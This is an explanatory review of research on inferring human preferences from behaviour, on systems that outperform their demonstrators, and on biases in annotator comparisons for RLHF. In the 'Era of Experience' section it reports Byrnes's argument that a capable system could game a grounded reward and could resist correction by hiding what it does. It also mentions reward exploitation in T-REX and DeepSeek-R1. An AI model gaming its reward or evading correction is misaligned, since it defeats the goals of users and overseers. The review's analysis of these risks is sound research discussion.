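Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set up the problem as follows. A person has a true reward function R* and a planner g. The designer doesn't know g and assumes a different planner, f. With unlimited data, the designer's system settles on a reward function R′ that would produce the observed behaviour if f were right:

f(R′) = g(R*)

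The assumed planner f is robust to the real planner g if every R′ that satisfies this equation is close enough to R*, f would give a close enough answer if it were correct, and f can account for anything the person might do. The 2023 paper uses two all-or-nothing tests of "close enough". The strict test requires R′ to rank all possible ways of behaving in the same order as R*. The looser test only requires that the same ways of behaving are best under both.

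The assumption that people always choose optimally fails both tests if it is wrong in any way. Boltzmann rationality passes the looser test as long as the person takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best actions most often, even if their mistakes don't follow the exponential formula. It passes the strict test only if nothing but the value of β is wrong. A third common model, maximum causal entropy, assumes that people trade reward against keeping their behaviour random. It passes the strict test only if nothing but the weight on randomness is wrong.

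A wrong β does little harm until designers pool data from different people. Boltzmann rationality can also handle almost any pattern of random slips, but not a temptation that people usually give in to. Even the looser test requires people to choose the better option more often than the worse one, and someone who would be better off with fruit but takes crisps most afternoons does not meet that condition.

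### A small mistake about patience

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount rate, the number γ that makes later rewards count for less. In 2023 Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct γ would still give a nearly correct reward function, but an all-or-nothing test could not show this. They re-examined the question using a graded measure of distance in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024).

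To measure how far apart two reward functions are, Skalse and Abate remove the parts of each that don't affect how it ranks behaviour, rescale what is left to a standard size, and halve the straight-line distance between the results. A distance of 0 means that the two functions rank all behaviour identically, and 1 means that they rank it in reverse. Unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart, as are almost all pairs. Subtracting one set of rewards from the other would be misleading, because doubling all of someone's rewards changes the numbers a lot without changing what the person wants, and a set of tiny rewards is numerically close to its negative, which expresses opposite wants. A small distance on Skalse and Abate's measure guarantees that a system pursuing the wrong reward function has low regret even in the worst case.

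By this measure, the presumption was wrong. If the assumed γ differs at all from the person's γ, none of the standard models can guarantee a distance below 0.5. This holds in every environment where actions affect what happens next.

Skalse and Abate explain the reason with a world of three states, which is easier to follow with a story and some numbers. A student can go straight to an exam or revise first. Revising brings an immediate reward a, which is negative because it is dull, and a later reward b. If going straight to the exam is worth 0, revising is worth a + γb. Suppose she revises 69 times in 100. With β = 1, the log odds are 0.8, so a + γb must be 0.8. A designer who assumes that γ is 0.9 will find that both of these reward functions fit perfectly:

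| Reward function | a | b | Value of revising if γ = 0.9 | Value of revising if γ = 0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | −1 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.78 |
| Extreme | −89.2 | 100 | 0.8 | −0.2 |

If the student's γ really is 0.9, it doesn't matter which reward function the system picks, since both favour revising. But if her γ is 0.89, the ambiguity becomes harmful, because the extreme reward function implies that she should skip revision even though she usually chooses to revise. The value of revising shifts by the error in γ times b, so the shift grows without limit as b increases.

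The example also shows that the theorem depends on huge costs and benefits that almost cancel out. If the designer knows that b is never more than 2, an error of 0.01 in γ shifts the value of revising by at most 0.02, which would change the advice only for a student who was nearly indifferent. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid the problem, though the restriction must not exclude the true one. Their definition also covers the worst case, so a single bad pair of reward functions is enough for a model to fail. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee that errors will be small, but it doesn't show that they are usually large. Still, published estimates of people's discount rates vary a good deal, so a designer is unlikely to get within 0.01. Large early costs followed by larger benefits are not unusual either, and training as a doctor is one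 example.

A mistake about the effects of people's actions leads to similar errors in the inferred values. For example, a robot might have slippery controls, so that steering right moves it straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for each of these moves. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. A person steering the slippery robot would behave identically under both, but with precise controls, steering right would earn 1 under the first and −1 under the second.

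Skalse and Abate also prove that if behaviour varies smoothly with reward, a tiny error in the observed behaviour can reverse the inferred preferences, but such a reversal need not do much harm. For example, someone who picks A 51 times in 100 is easy to confuse with someone who picks it 49 times. Their preferences are opposite but weak, so neither person loses much if a system gets them wrong. The distance measure doesn't reflect how small this loss is because it rescales all reward functions to the same size.

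### When a better model gives better values

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) had earlier reached a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although they also started with a worst case. When people choose from a continuous range of actions, someone can behave almost exactly as the designer assumes in every situation, and the squared error in the inferred reward can still be more than half the largest possible error. Hong and colleagues constructed such a person by changing the assumed behaviour only at the specific actions that appeared in the data. Real biases are very unlikely to be confined to those actions.

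Under two further conditions, they prove that the error stays in proportion:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 ÷ c) × divergence between real and assumed behaviour

Divergence here means Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another. It is 0 when the two match, and the formula averages it over the situations the person encounters. The number c measures how quickly the fit worsens as the reward moves away from its best-fitting value.

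One condition for the guarantee is that c is above 0 for both the real and the assumed behaviour. Roughly, if raising some reward makes an option less likely to be chosen, raising it further must not make that option more likely again. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better should never make them switch to vanilla. Many biases satisfy this condition, but Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates it. Even when the condition holds, the guarantee can be weak. In the Bradley–Terry model with reward gaps of up to 5, c is only about 0.007, so the squared error could be 300 times the divergence.

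The other condition is that exactly one reward function fits the data best. This condition accounts for most of the disagreement with Skalse and Abate, because it rules out pairs like the student's mild and extreme rewards. Skalse and Abate object that it is seldom true of real data. Hong and colleagues concede that the assumption is strong and say they made it to study a separate question.

They also work out how far a wrong discount rate can push behaviour from what the designer expects:

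divergence ≤ 2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × (error in γ) ÷ ((1 − assumed γ) × (1 − real γ))

With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount rates of 0.9 and 0.89, the limit on the divergence is about 3.6. At that limit, the designer's model could give a probability of under 3% to something the person always does. The actual divergence may be far smaller, but the formula gives only a weak guarantee.

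The experiments are more encouraging than the formulas. In small grid worlds, simulated travellers chose between a nearby stopping place and a more valuable goal beyond pools of lava. Some underestimated their chance of slipping, and others gave too little weight to later rewards. As these biases grew, the inferred value of the goal gradually became less accurate.

Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing a version of Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended not to allow for gravity, and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The system had to infer the pad's position from their play. Its model of the players mixed near-perfect play with a program trained to imitate them, and its answers became more accurate as the share of imitation increased. This is good evidence that errors in the inferred values can shrink steadily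 as the model of the chooser improves. But the system had only one number to infer, and the better models relied more on imitating the players, so nobody had to work out what the players were getting wrong.

### What else could the person have chosen?

A choice model also needs a list of options, and designers often have to guess it. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because she hasn't noticed the cheaper, larger packet nearby. With only one option, the Boltzmann formula gives her choice a probability of 1 whatever her tastes, so the purchase reveals nothing about them. A robot that assumes she saw both packets will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

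Freedman and colleagues simulated this kind of mistake in four grid worlds containing lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best route they could think of, and a robot tried to infer the person's rewards using the wrong list of possible routes. The typical mistake did no harm, since the median regret was 0 for every type of error. But when the best route was missing from the person's list and each list contained routes that the other lacked, the average regret was 2.06, slightly more than the goal was worth. When the best route was still missing but the robot's list contained everything on the person's list, the average was only 0.23.

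A few runs with very high regret account for the higher average, including one with a regret of nearly 25. In one example, a person could think of only two routes, both bad, and chose the one with slightly less lava. Every route on the robot's list was shorter and had less lava than the chosen one, so the robot inferred that the person wanted a long route through lava.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards assuming that the person chose from a long list of options. A list that includes everything the person considered will usually contain something worse than what they chose, which stops the robot from getting their wants exactly backwards. But this works only when people compare several options, and a shopper in a hurry may not. In the peanuts example, the robot assumed a longer list than the shopper's and still got her wants backwards, because her list had no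 second packet to reject.

### More demonstrations do not help

Collecting more data doesn't correct a wrong model of the chooser. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) shows this clearly. Its system looks for the most informative environments in which to have an expert give demonstrations. A robotics laboratory, for example, might change the weight or friction of an object between demonstrations. If the expert behaves as the system assumes, the loss from acting on the learned reward shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of rounds of demonstrations.

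If the expert is slightly mistaken about the goal of the task, the limit becomes

loss ≲ (a term that shrinks as demonstrations accumulate) + (the expert's own shortfall)

The symbol ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor". The expert's shortfall is how much worse the expert does than someone who pursued the true reward perfectly. Villin and colleagues conclude that "no amount of demonstrations removes this bias."

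The same formula applies when the system is wrong about how random the expert is. The expert's shortfall then grows at most with the square of the mismatch, so a small mismatch causes very little shortfall. Skalse and Abate counted this kind of mistake as harmless because they compared only rankings, whereas Villin and colleagues also score how random the behaviour is.

The system ends up roughly as bad as its expert and no worse. However, the proof assumes that one slightly wrong reward function explains the expert's behaviour in every environment. That assumption fails for a person who eats well at home but badly next to a doughnut shop.

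### Modelling the mistakes

The obvious remedy is to include people's mistakes in the model. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for false beliefs and for a bias called hyperbolic discounting. A hyperbolic discounter divides the value of something d days away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. With k = 1, they prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 to them now. But they prefer $110 in 31 days, worth $3.44 now, to $100 in 30 days, worth $3.23. When the thirtieth day comes, they change their mind and take the $100.

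This can explain why someone sets out for one restaurant and ends up in another. Suppose Alice values a meal at a vegetarian café at 10 and a doughnut at 6. She starts five steps from the café and three from a doughnut shop on the way. With k = 1 and d counted in steps, the café is worth 10 ÷ 6, or 1.67, and the doughnut 6 ÷ 4, or 1.5, so she heads for the café. Two steps later, the café is worth 10 ÷ 4, or 2.5, and the doughnut 6 ÷ 2, or 3, so she buys a doughnut instead. Evans and colleagues call an agent like Alice naive because she doesn't foresee the switch. A sophisticated agent, Beth, foresees it and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

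Their program calculates how probable many combinations of preferences, beliefs, impatience, foresight and random error are, given what the person did. In one test, an agent went to the doughnut shop twice and to the café once, by the long route. A model without hyperbolic discounting infers a preference for doughnuts and treats the café trip as a random error. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café, since a person who simply liked doughnuts would have no reason to take a detour around the doughnut shop.

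Evans and colleagues showed the same three trips to 50 people, and 54% of them also inferred a preference for the café. With a margin of error of 7 points, that is hard to tell from an even split. The result was stronger among 120 people who were told that the agent knew the area and had seen it choose the café before. They rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation of its route. These experiments show that the program's inferences are somewhat like people's, but not that either are right, because the agent was fictional and had no real preference to check against. The program also assumes that the undiscounted values are what the agent really wants. Most people would probably agree about doughnuts, but it is still an assumption about which of Alice's two opinions counts.

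### Can mistakes be informative?

A designer who knows what kind of mistakes someone makes can sometimes learn more from those mistakes than from perfect choices. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, give the example of a driver merging into traffic. A far-sighted driver merges and stays in lane whether they like driving fast or slowly. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake only if they like speed. A designer who knows that the driver is short-sighted can therefore tell from their behaviour whether they like speed, which would be impossible with the far-sighted driver.

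Random errors can be informative in the same way. If β is known, how often someone mistakenly picks B shows how strongly they prefer A, whereas a perfectly rational person would pick A every time, however slight the preference.

Chan and colleagues simulated eight kinds of irrationality in 20 small, randomly generated worlds, and tested how well an observer who knew the exact bias could identify the simulated person's rewards from 64 possibilities. For seven of the eight, the observer was more accurate with at least one strength of the bias than when the person was perfectly rational. The exception was a model of how people weigh gains and losses. Many other strengths, particularly extreme ones, made the observer less accurate. The simulations don't show whether real people's biases have the helpful strengths.

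Chan and colleagues used simulated people because nobody knows a real person's reward function, and if people were asked for theirs, their answers could be biased too. When the observer treated a systematically biased person as merely noisy, the results could be worse than if it had ignored the person's behaviour and kept its initial guess. An observer that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed noise, which suggests that a rough model of a real bias is worth having.

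Modelling the wrong bias can also cause harm. Shah and colleagues imagine a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. She underestimated the work, as people often do. A system that attributed her behaviour to hyperbolic discounting might decide that she enjoys writing late at night, and delete her draft so that she can enjoy writing it again.

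### Learning the mistakes from data

People have more biases than anyone can list, so one option is to have a system learn them, as Shah and colleagues tried with their neural network. They tested two approaches. One started the network from optimal planning, which assumes that people are close to optimal. The other gave it some tasks for which it already knew the person's rewards, so that it could learn the person's mistakes and use what it learned on other tasks. Both approaches assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks.

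Learning how a person plans could work better than assuming the wrong bias. But the neural network was only an approximate planner, and using it instead of an exact one reduced accuracy much more than learning the bias improved it. Shah and colleagues concluded that designers would need to combine data with what psychologists already know about human biases. Better networks than those of 2019 might well reduce the loss, but they would not remove the need for the assumptions.

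Later work, such as the 2026 study of language models' preferences and errors, has kept to that middle course. In a long review, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) argue that a complete account of how wants lead to actions would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science. They expect any model to be somewhat misspecified, except possibly in very narrow domains.

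Of the assumptions that Shah and colleagues tried, the most practical seems to be that the rewards are known for some tasks. An experimenter can create such tasks by paying people for points in a game, and can then record the mistakes they make. However, Shah and colleagues warn that people probably have different biases in different tasks, so someone who plays too cautiously for points may still be reckless with her savings.

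## Can a system trained on demonstrations do better than its demonstrators?

A demonstration contains evidence about how to act and about what the action is for. A recording of a commuter's drive to work shows how they moved the wheel and pedals, but it is also evidence of their goal, which was presumably to arrive safely and on time. If the commuter brakes too late at junctions, a system that learns the movements will do the same, while a system that learns the goal could brake earlier and drive better than the commuter.

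It is hard to infer a driver's purpose from their movements alone, because a wrong model of the driver can lead to a wrong inference. Systems that have outperformed their demonstrators have mostly relied on information beyond the demonstrations.

### How copied mistakes build up

Behavioural cloning, or plain imitation, rewards a system as much for predicting a demonstrator's mistakes as for predicting their good decisions, so the system learns both.

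The system also makes errors of its own, and these can accumulate. The commuter never drifted towards the kerb, so the recordings contain no example of steering back. If the system drifts slightly that way, it may steer wrongly and end up in a position even less like those in the recordings.

Suppose a system goes wrong on 1% of steps in familiar situations. If it always recovers at once, it will make one mistake in 100 steps on average. If it never recovers, so that every step after the first mistake is also wrong, it will average about 37. Over 10 steps without recovery, it will average about 0.5 mistakes, so making the task 10 times longer produces about 70 times as many. Real systems fall between these extremes.

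Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) note in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* that cloning is known to generalise badly without substantial human feedback and correction. For example, an expert could watch the system drive and show it what to do whenever it drifts. This helps with the drift, but the system is still copying the expert.

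IRL is supposed to recover the demonstrator's purpose, but it usually looks for a reward function under which the demonstrator's behaviour is close to optimal. It therefore treats a commuter's habit of braking late as a preference for braking late. As Brown and colleagues point out, this ties the system's performance to the demonstrator's. They mention one early exception, a 2008 proof by Umar Syed and Robert Schapire that a system can be guaranteed to outperform its demonstrator if it is told in advance which features of a situation are good and which are bad. An engineer might tell it, for instance, that collisions are bad and punctuality is good, which gives it information about the purpose that doesn't come from watching the commuter.

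### Averaging out the mistakes

A system can also do better than its demonstrators by learning from many of them, provided they make different mistakes. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) studied how this works in chess.

They first proved that plain imitation is not enough. If k players contribute equally to the data, a perfect imitator plays each move with the average of their probabilities:

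P(move) = (P₁(move) + P₂(move) + … + Pₖ(move)) ÷ k

Its expected score is then the average of the players' expected scores, which can't be higher than the best player's.

The imitator can do better by always playing the players' most common move. Engineers control this with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, the system plays each move about as often as the players did. Near 0, it almost always plays the most common one, which works like a majority vote.

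Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the best move, and the rest divide equally among six different blunders. A system that copies players at random finds the best move 40% of the time, but one that chooses the most common move finds it every time, since each blunder is chosen by only 10% of players. If the other 60% all make the same blunder, the second system makes it every time and does worse than the first. Choosing the most common decision removes independent errors but makes shared ones more frequent, which is a problem for learning from human decisions in general, since many human biases are widely shared.

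To test the idea, Zhang and colleagues trained small language models on written records of games from Lichess, an online chess server. Each model trained only on games by players rated up to a certain limit, without being given the rules or a picture of the board. It then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish to establish its rating. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached roughly 1450 to 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

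The gains seem to come mainly from avoiding occasional blunders. For the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 plays rather like one rated 1500 who makes random errors, but that a player rated 1500 does not play like one rated 2000 who makes random errors. As evidence, they found that the stronger players' moves were less varied, although they could measure this only in positions that came up often. They caution that removing errors in this way does not show that a model can find solutions that human experts could not.

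### Ranking the attempts

People who perform a task badly can often still tell which of two attempts went better. Brown and colleagues' method, T-REX, uses this ability by learning from demonstrations ranked from worst to best. It looks for a reward function that gives higher-ranked demonstrations higher reward, rather than one that scores all the demonstrations well. Each ranked pair serves as a comparison in the Bradley–Terry model, with the higher-ranked attempt as the winner.

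A reward of zero for everything fits any single expert's behaviour, but it doesn't fit the rankings because it predicts them no better than chance. Once T-REX has a reward function that fits the rankings, it trains a new system to maximise that reward.

Learning a reward from ranked demonstrations makes it possible to do better than the best one. If a simulated runner covers one metre in the worst demonstration, two in the next and three in the best, the learned reward may increase with distance, and a system trained on it will try to run ten. But if the runner also leans further forward each time, a reward for leaning would fit the ranking equally well, and the system might learn to lean so far that it falls.

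In their main test, Brown and colleagues used eight Atari video games, with 12 demonstrations of each. They hid the score from the system while it was learning the reward. The table compares the best demonstration with T-REX and with a system that cloned the demonstrations:

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | Cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 568 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 13 |
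| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 8 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2,167 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −21 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 150 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 88 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games and more than doubled that demonstration's score in four. Cloning did worse than the average demonstration in every game. T-REX's most striking result, in Q*bert, is probably the least informative, because the learned reward predicted scores poorly there. The system happened to find a trick that no demonstration contained, which was to score points by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board. In Hero, the system scored nothing, apparently because the learned reward extrapolated badly.

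The conditions in this test were favourable because the demonstrators were partly trained programs and the rankings came from the true game scores. In another test, Brown and colleagues paid online workers to watch pairs of clips and say which showed the better performance. They took the most common of six answers for each pair, but only 63% to 88% of the resulting rankings matched the scores. T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. When it learned from human novices' attempts, ranked by true score, it beat the best human attempt in three of five games.

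These results show that a system trained on people's judgments can perform much better than the judges themselves, or than the demonstrators they judge. But the judgments have to be roughly right about what counts as better. If the workers had consistently favoured flashy play over higher scores, T-REX would have extrapolated towards flashier play.

### Learning from results

When a computer can check success directly, a system may not need any human examples. The best-known case is the board game Go. In March 2016, the AI company DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. According to Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, AlphaGo had first learned from thousands of games played by human amateurs and professionals. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, began with random moves and learned only by playing against itself.

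Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe the training as a loop:

1. A neural network looks at a position and estimates the probability of playing each move and the chance of winning.
2. A search program uses these estimates to explore how the game might continue, running 1,600 simulations before each move. The search usually finds better moves than the network's first guesses.
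3. At the end of the game, the rules determine the winner, who gets a reward of 1, while the loser gets −1.
4. The network trains to predict both the moves that the search selected and the eventual winner. A better network then makes the next search stronger.

After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. This score exaggerates the benefit of doing without human games, because the new program also had a better network. Two changes in its design each added about 600 points on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. AlphaGo Master is a fairer opponent because it used the new design but also learned from human games. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat Master by 89 games to 11.

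Silver and colleagues compared AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself to play, with a network of identical design that they trained to predict experts' moves. The expert-trained network started out stronger and remained better at predicting what experts would do, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours. Judging the two programs by their agreement with experts would therefore have favoured the weaker player. AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered standard sequences of corner moves that professionals use, and later came to prefer variations that were previously unknown.

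Go is an unusually convenient task because its rules are fixed and every game has a winner. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a similar approach for language models. One model, R1-Zero, learned to solve problems in mathematics, programming and logic without any worked examples at this stage of training. It received one reward for a correct final answer and another for presenting the answer in the required format. A program could check both, for instance by comparing a number with the known solution or running the model's code on test cases.

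The model made 16 attempts at each question, and the training favoured attempts that did better than the rest of their group:

advantage = (reward for this attempt − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose all 16 attempts have the right format and four reach the right answer. The correctness reward then averages 0.25, with a standard deviation of about 0.43. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so the model becomes more likely to reason as it did in the successful attempts, without anyone having to identify which steps were good.

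During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor. It began to check its work and try alternative approaches. DeepSeek's researchers suspected that learning from human solutions would have limited it, partly because people often leave out the steps in which they check and reconsider. The evidence for this is weak. Another model, which they fine-tuned on a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning, scored only 59% on the same competition. Further training with rewards for correct answers raised its score to 74%, slightly below R1-Zero's. But the researchers attribute the 59% to the small size of the dataset, and the final model, R1, which also learned from such examples, reached 79.8%.

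R1-Zero still depended on human writing. It started from a model that had already learned from an enormous collection of web pages and books, including a lot of mathematics. This training made the model good enough to answer some questions correctly, and the checker could then reward those answers. If all 16 attempts at a question are wrong, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing about how to answer it.

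R1-Zero's output was also hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. A reward based only on the final answer does not penalise either problem. To make R1 more pleasant to use, the company added rewards from models trained to judge helpfulness and safety. It used these rewards only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, because longer training made the model more likely to exploit their flaws. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that a dependable reward is difficult to build for tasks such as writing.

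### Who chooses the results that count?

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, think that AI should rely much more on the results of actions. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they object to what they call human prejudgement, in which an expert decides whether an action is good without seeing what it leads to. For example, a doctor might approve a health assistant's advice before anyone has tried it. They argue that this usually limits how well a system can perform, because it can't discover a strategy that its judges fail to appreciate. They suggest that a system trained on the expert answers of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical problems in terms of spirits.

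"Welcome to the Era of Experience" argues that rewards should be grounded, meaning that they come from the consequences of an action. An assistant that teaches Spanish could get its reward from exam results, and one that designs materials from measurements of their strength. People can still supply the measurements. Someone who eats a cake and says it was delicious is reporting a consequence, whereas an expert who approves the recipe is only predicting one.

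The argument is strongest where experts' predictions are poor and results arrive quickly. It is weaker as a general claim about human judgment, since people can recognise many achievements that they couldn't have produced or planned. T-REX beat its demonstrators with the help of quite unreliable human rankings. Learning from results can also be slow or dangerous. A health assistant shouldn't learn which drug combinations are fatal by recommending them, and Silver and Sutton accept that trials of new drugs will still take time.

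Someone also has to choose which consequences count, which is a harder problem. Silver and Sutton list dozens of possible signals, including profit, hunger, exam results and energy consumption. They propose that a neural network should select and combine signals to suit the user's goal, rather than that a general assistant should maximise any one of them. If a user asks to become fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The system would then adjust the combination based on the user's satisfaction.

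Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, replies that a capable system could maximise such a reward in ways that nobody wanted. It could attach the user's step counter to a paint shaker, or force the user to exercise endlessly. Silver and Sutton expect people to notice such problems and correct the reward gradually, though they admit there is no guarantee of perfect alignment. Byrnes agrees that this works for today's systems, but he argues that a sufficiently good planner would foresee the correction and act to prevent it, perhaps by hiding what it was doing. This prediction concerns systems much better at planning than those of 2025, and it is disputed. Whether or not it is right, a step counter measures only steps, and somebody still has to decide how much steps matter compared with sleep or an evening of reading.

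The reward in this proposal therefore still depends on human judgment. People choose and adjust the goal, and the system finds out how to reach it. This division of labour is sensible when people know what they want better than they know how to get it. But the user's satisfaction is itself a human judgment and can have the same biases as any other.

### Choosing experiments

Scientific research is an interesting test because experts' judgment about which experiments to run seems hard to put into rules. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured part of this judgment by its results. They wrote eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing data for training a language model. A person or a model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI system did all the programming. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on a single powerful chip.

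Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and measured how much computing a model needed to match the best human attempt at each one. If the expert took 40 hours to reach some score and a model took 20, the model was twice as efficient. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' attempts, including their pay.

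The experts in this study competed against the model rather than providing demonstrations for it, so the study doesn't show how the model acquired its skill. It does show that a system can surpass experts at decisions that people often attribute to taste. The comparison was possible because every problem had a score that didn't depend on the experts' opinions.

The score also made the problems easier than much real research. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid it on four of the problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times that of the experts, who had been able to see the score. With so few problems, the drop could be due to chance. Nobody had to decide which problems were worth solving. Jaffe and Sherburn also classified 540 solutions by various models and found no newly invented components, although the human solutions had none either. The best experts were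 better at telling a real improvement from a lucky run. They measured early on how much results varied by chance, which another strong model, Claude Fable 5.1, rarely did.

The evidence is less impressive when success is a matter of judgment. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) asked six leading models to propose follow-up experiments to recent papers on language processing and rank them before seeing any results. Other models then judged the outcomes. The proposers' first choices matched the judges' favourites more often than random picks would have, but Kanke couldn't show that they were better than the experiments the models had proposed first. The study didn't compare the models with human experts, so it doesn't show whether people would have done better.

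A system can therefore surpass its demonstrators when something other than their behaviour defines success. In Go and mathematics, that definition also provided the training signal. Averaging improved the chess models without any reward, but games against Stockfish were needed to show that they had become stronger and not just more conventional. A system that gives advice about careers or friendships could average people's decisions just as easily, but there is no agreed measure of success to show whether this had improved its advice.

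## What do annotators' comparisons measure?

When a computer can't check whether an answer is good, engineers can ask annotators which of two answers is better. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, an even split implies that the two are about equally good.

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues identify three assumptions in this practice: annotators have preferences about the answers, the task captures those preferences, and pooling the labels recovers the truth when annotators disagree. They think these assumptions are reasonable when one answer is clearly better, but doubtful when annotators have to judge values or apply a vague criterion. If asked which answer is more "helpful", one annotator may look for information and another for comfort. Each would give the same answer every time, so repeating the question would not reveal that they were judging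 different things.

### Close differences and hidden differences

Annotators may also split evenly because they can't see a difference that matters. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with a blood thinner. Two answers are equally fluent and long, but one leaves out the risk of internal bleeding. Annotators who know little about medicine and have a minute for each comparison may choose almost at random, and the reward model will then barely penalize the omission.

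In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Wenqian Xing describes such choices with a formula:

log odds of choosing A over B = η + β × (R(A) − R(B))

R is the reward that an annotator would assign to an answer after taking in everything relevant. β measures how strongly the difference in reward between two answers affects the choice. Xing calls it attention, though it also covers effort and skill. It plays the same role as the sensitivity parameter in Boltzmann rationality, but it can change from one comparison to the next. η is the annotator's default, a tendency to favour one answer regardless of R. It might come from the order of the answers, their length or a confident tone.

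With no default, a gap of 0.1 and an attention of 1 give log odds of 0.1, so the better answer wins about 52.5% of the time. A gap of 2 and an attention of 0.05 give the same result. It hardly matters which answer the system learns to give if the two differ by only 0.1, but a hidden difference of 2 may separate sound advice from dangerous advice.

Defaults matter more when attention is low. Suppose a short answer is better than a long one by 0.3, and annotators have a default of 0.5 towards length. With an attention of 1, the long answer wins 55% of the time. With an attention of 0.1, it wins 62% of the time, because the lower attention shrinks the real difference to 0.03 but leaves the default at 0.5.

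The formula draws on the economic theory of rational inattention, in which people gather information only while it is worth the effort. Xing presents the formula as a simplification that the theory motivates but does not prove.

### How correct majorities can produce a wrong ranking

Xing's main example has three answers, A, B and C, with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and no defaults. One way to picture it is that B and C are short and have the same layout, so C's mistake stands out when annotators see them together. A is long and technical, and most annotators only skim it. With one choice of numbers, the comparisons come out as follows:

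| Comparison | True gap | Attention | Log odds | How often the better answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A against C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| B against C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 88% |

The majority is right about every pair. But if annotators compare each pair 100 times, A wins 60 + 60 = 120 comparisons and B wins 40 + 88 = 128. When all the pairs come up equally often, the Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by their total wins, so it puts B first.

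To find the fitted rewards, set C's reward to 0 and call the other two a and b. The fitted model must predict the right total number of wins for each answer. For small gaps, log odds of x correspond to a probability of about ½ + x/4, so matching total wins means matching total log odds:

For A: (a − b) + a = 0.4 + 0.4

For B: (b − a) + b = −0.4 + 2

The solution is a = 1.07 and b = 1.33. Without the approximation, the rewards are about 0.98 and 1.11, and B still comes first. The fitted model predicts that B will beat A 53 times in 100, although annotators chose A 60 times.

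The three log odds are inconsistent. If A leads B by 0.4 and B leads C by 2, A should lead C by 2.4, but it leads by only 0.4. No three rewards can produce all these figures, so the fit is a compromise that depends on how often the designer shows each pair. If A and B had appeared together three times as often as the other pairs, the fit would have put A first with the same log odds. The inconsistency would disappear if attention were the same in every comparison, since the fitted rewards would then be the true rewards multiplied by a constant.

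### Why more labels or a larger model would not help

Even with a million labels for each pair, annotators would still choose the better answers 60%, 60% and 88% of the time. A larger reward model could detect subtler features of the answers, but it would still have to give each answer a single reward.

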